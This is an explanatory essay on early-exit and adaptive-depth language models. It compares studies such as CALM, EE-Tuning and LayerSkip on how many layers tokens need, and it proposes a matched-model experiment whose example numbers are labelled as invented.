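CALM tests how much the skipped layers contribute to later tokens. Schuster and colleagues filled the skipped layers with copies of each token's last computed state. In the most extreme version, the decoder could attend only to the first-layer states of the tokens it had already generated. The summaries still scored 38.31, almost the same as the full model's, so this decoder could do nearly as well without the upper-layer states of earlier tokens.

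This result doesn't even carry over to every exit-trained model. When Shan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with exit losses, copying states made it repeat a meaningless fragment instead of translating a German sentence that the ordinary version had translated mostly correctly. Some of the difference may arise because T5's decoder can always attend to the complete encoder states for the source text, while Llama has only the states in its own stack.

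In ordinary models, later layers can still be important for the current answer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, gave Pythia-6.9B a multiple-choice question with options A to D. At one layer, they replaced the state at the answer position with the state from a question about whether a review was positive or negative. The model still answered with one of the four letters if they did this in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" if they did it after a transition point.

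The early state evidently didn't yet determine even the set of candidate answers. When Gupta and colleagues decoded the layers with the tuned lens, the valid options usually reached the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the model selected among them later. Removing the upper half would therefore remove much of the computation that makes this selection.

### Exits on an untouched backbone

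Some adaptive-depth models avoid the problem of altered layers by keeping the original model frozen. In *EE-Tuning* (2024), Pan, Chen and colleagues added exit heads to Llama 2-Chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and trained only those heads, on about 1.3 billion tokens. Each head had a feed-forward block, a normalisation step and its own output matrix. With exits at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the depth, the models generated text 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, with no drop in benchmark scores.

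The backbone is still an ordinary model, so this speed-up is evidence about ordinary layers. For a fair number of tokens, the intermediate state must contain enough information for the new head to produce an acceptable word with high confidence. CALM can't show this about ordinary layers. The effect is moderate, since even a 1.6-fold speed-up saves only 37.5 per cent of the time.

However, an early exit may not produce the same word as the full chat model. Pan and colleagues trained the exit heads to predict ordinary text, while Llama 2-Chat had further training to suit human preferences. Early exits sometimes scored higher than the full model, and they suggest that the heads may have avoided some of the performance loss caused by that further training. A good score at an early exit therefore doesn't show that the exit reproduces the full model's answer.

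When Pan and colleagues then trained the whole 7B model further, the exit losses kept falling smoothly, while the final loss dropped quickly and then stayed level. This suggests that letting the backbone change can improve the exits, but the heads also kept learning. Training only the heads for the same additional time would show how much the backbone contributed.

Light fine-tuning gives another reason to trust exit-trained models as evidence about ordinary transformers. If a short run is enough to produce early answers, the layers probably already computed much of what was needed, because redirecting an existing result should be easier than learning a new computation. The loss-basin results for a small image network also suggest that exit training can adapt an ordinary solution without replacing it.

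But the amount of training described as "light" varies widely. LayerSkip's further pretraining of Llama 2 used 40 times as many tokens as EE-Tuning needed to train its heads. A model's weights can also stay close to their starting values while the behaviour we want to measure changes.

### Adapters against whole-model fine-tuning

Hůla and colleagues trained exits in both ways on the same models to judge how positive a review was. Their main method reads the review sentence by sentence and runs more layers as each sentence arrives. For comparison, they tested ordinary exits that read the whole review. Each layer had its own small classifier (an adapter).

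In one version, they trained only the classifiers. In the other, they also fine-tuned the language model with LoRA, which adds small trained matrices to its frozen weights. Every layer had an exit loss, with a weight of 0.8 for the last layer and 0.1 for each of the others. The table shows the highest accuracy at any layer, followed by the number of layers needed to come within two percentage points of it:

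| Model | Reviews | Adapters only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 layers | Steam, 2 classes | 95%, 10 layers | 97%, 10 layers |
| | MMS, 3 classes | 77%, 12 layers | 80%, 15 layers |
| | Amazon, 5 classes | 61%, 11 layers | 65%, 15 layers |
| Gemma 3n E4B, 35 layers | Steam, 2 classes | 94%, 15 layers | 96%, 14 layers |
| | MMS, 3 classes | 74%, 15 layers | 78%, 20 layers |
| | Amazon, 5 classes | 55%, 16 layers | 63%, 19 layers |

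Across all four models in the study, fine-tuning increased the number of layers needed to come within two points of the model's best accuracy in seven of the twelve cases and reduced it in three. The increases are surprising for training that includes exit losses, but the fine-tuned models also had a higher best accuracy, which raised the accuracy they needed to reach.

Fine-tuning can let a model reach a fixed accuracy in fewer layers, even when it needs more layers to meet a standard based on its own performance. On Steam, Llama 3.1 reached about 93 per cent after 10 layers with adapters only and after 8 layers with fine-tuning. On MMS, it reached about 75 per cent after 12 layers with adapters only and about 76 per cent after 11 layers with fine-tuning.

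The details of exit training also matter. When Hůla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 with LayerSkip on Steam, its best accuracy was again 97 per cent, but it needed 12 layers instead of 10 to come within two points of that figure.

In the same study, fine-tuning Gemma on MMS lowered accuracy in the early stages of the sentence-by-sentence method and raised it in the later ones, although the loss rewarded early answers. The training schedule may partly explain this. The classifiers got 20 passes over the data when trained alone and only two during fine-tuning, and the learning rates differed by a factor of ten. The study also has no model fine-tuned without exit losses, so it can't separate the effect of those losses from the effect of learning the task.

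A classifier can recover the sentiment of most Steam reviews from about a third of the layers of a frozen Llama 3.1 model. This is stronger evidence about an ordinary model than any result from CALM, though only for a simple task.

### When the exit head does the work

When an exit on a frozen backbone is accurate, the exit head may have computed the answer itself, so the accuracy doesn't prove that the backbone had already computed it. The classifiers of Hůla and colleagues are two-layer networks with 256 hidden units, trained on the correct labels, and they take averages over the tokens of a sentence as input. The state at an early layer might contain little more than which words appear in the review. A classifier could learn to weigh "refund" against "masterpiece" even if the language model had not yet computed the review's overall sentiment.

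Pan and colleagues compared heads of different sizes on the 13B model. At each exit, adding a feed-forward block gave a lower loss than a normalised output matrix alone, and adding a complete transformer layer gave the lowest loss. An exit after 5 of the 40 layers with its own transformer layer is a six-layer network whose last layer was trained to produce the output directly. The lower loss could come from decoding the existing state better, from new computation in the head (as in the exclusive-or example), or from both.

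A simple control is to attach the same kind of head to the input vectors, before the first layer, where its predictions can't come from the backbone's computation. Another is to attach it after the last layer, where that computation is complete, and check whether it still improves on the original head. As with the tuned lens, all these heads should be trained to match the model's own final probabilities.

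A very simple head can miss answers that the backbone has computed, so results from heads of several sizes are more informative than results from one. If a linear map already recovers most answers at layer 12, that is strong evidence that the backbone computed them, but the evidence is much weaker if only a head with its own attention can recover them.

### Whether the same tokens are hard

In CALM's example outputs, the tokens that used the most layers were often verbs or came at the start of a sentence. Schuster and colleagues report this only as an observation and leave the question of what makes a token difficult to later work. Finding out whether the same tokens are hard for ordinary models would first require a reliable ranking of tokens by difficulty in an ordinary model, which we don't have.

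Shan and colleagues used the output head to read Llama 2's layers as it translated. The model reached verbs at layer 23.6 on average, later than nouns but earlier than punctuation and words like "the". Gupta and colleagues read four ordinary models, including Llama 2 7B, with the tuned lens and found nearly the reverse, with punctuation and function words appearing before nouns, verbs and adjectives. They conclude that easier tokens need fewer layers.

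The difference may come partly from what each method predicts when it has little information. A probe that predicts "the" almost everywhere will be right at very early layers whenever the answer is "the". At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of the tuned lens's top words were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third at the last layer. Nearly 80 per cent of these early predictions later changed.

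Gupta and colleagues recorded the first layer at which the word the model finally predicted reached a given rank, so a lucky guess counted as an early answer. For factual questions, they also recorded the last layer at which the word crossed that rank, and got similar results. The same check on function words would show how much of the apparent ease of predicting them comes from guessing.

The results are more consistent for the beginnings of words and names. In the factual test, the first token of an answer such as "New York City" needed more layers than the rest. Shan and colleagues found the same for the first token of a word split into several. CALM's examples of late exits at the start of sentences also fit this pattern. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from the text itself and appear under any training method, since the start of a phrase leaves more possibilities open than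 its continuation. But CALM gives only a handful of examples, and averages over groups of tokens can agree even when the results for individual tokens differ.

### A test with matched models

Deciding between these conclusions requires two models with the same size, starting weights and training data, in the same order. Only one should have exit losses, and neither should use layer dropout. Both should process the same fixed text. At each layer, researchers would take one prediction through the output head and one through a simple trained probe, then record the layer after which each prediction stops changing. They should compare positions where the two models predict the same word at the final layer.

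Suppose that each model has 32 layers. The following numbers are invented and show the share of tokens that have settled by layer 16:

| Method of reading (invented numbers) | Ordinary model | Exit-trained model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output head | 20% | 65% | 45 points |
| Trained probe | 55% | 67% | 12 points |

Exit training more than triples the number of early answers we can decode with the output head, a difference of 45 points. With the probe, the difference shrinks to 12 points, because the probe can decode most of these answers in the ordinary model too. Nearly three quarters of the apparent change is therefore in how readable the answers are to the output head. The remaining 12 points could be computation that moved to an earlier layer, or answers in the ordinary model that the probe was too simple to decode.

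If the probe results had instead been 25 per cent for the ordinary model and 67 per cent for the exit-trained one, 42 of the 45 points would remain. We would then conclude that exit training had mostly moved computation. The exit-trained model gives 65 per cent of its answers by layer 16 in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from its behaviour alone.

To test what the later layers do, researchers would take the tokens that look settled by layer 16 when the output head is applied to the ordinary model, stop each one there, and copy its state into the layers above. The top word at that position can't change, because the head already gives it at layer 16, so they would measure the word's probability and the predictions at later positions. If the average probability fell from 0.80 to 0.55, or accuracy on the next 20 tokens fell from 50 to 46 per cent (also invented numbers), the later layers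 would clearly have been contributing to the model's output. For tokens that look settled only with the probe, the later layers at least put the answer into a form that the output head can use.

Researchers would also need a second ordinary model, trained from different starting weights, to know how closely the order in which tokens settle matches between two ordinary models. If that correlation were 0.8, a correlation of 0.75 between the ordinary and exit-trained models would mean that the same tokens are hard in both kinds of model, while 0.3 would mean that exit training had largely changed which tokens settle late. Comparing tokens of similar frequency would also help, because early guesses of common words could otherwise create a false agreement.

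A small version of this experiment would probably take little compute, since Jiang and colleagues trained their matched GPT-2 models only briefly. But those models started from the same pretrained GPT-2, so comparing them can show only how a short period of exit training changes layers that already work. Researchers would have to train both models from scratch to find out whether exit losses change how a language model learns to organise its computation.
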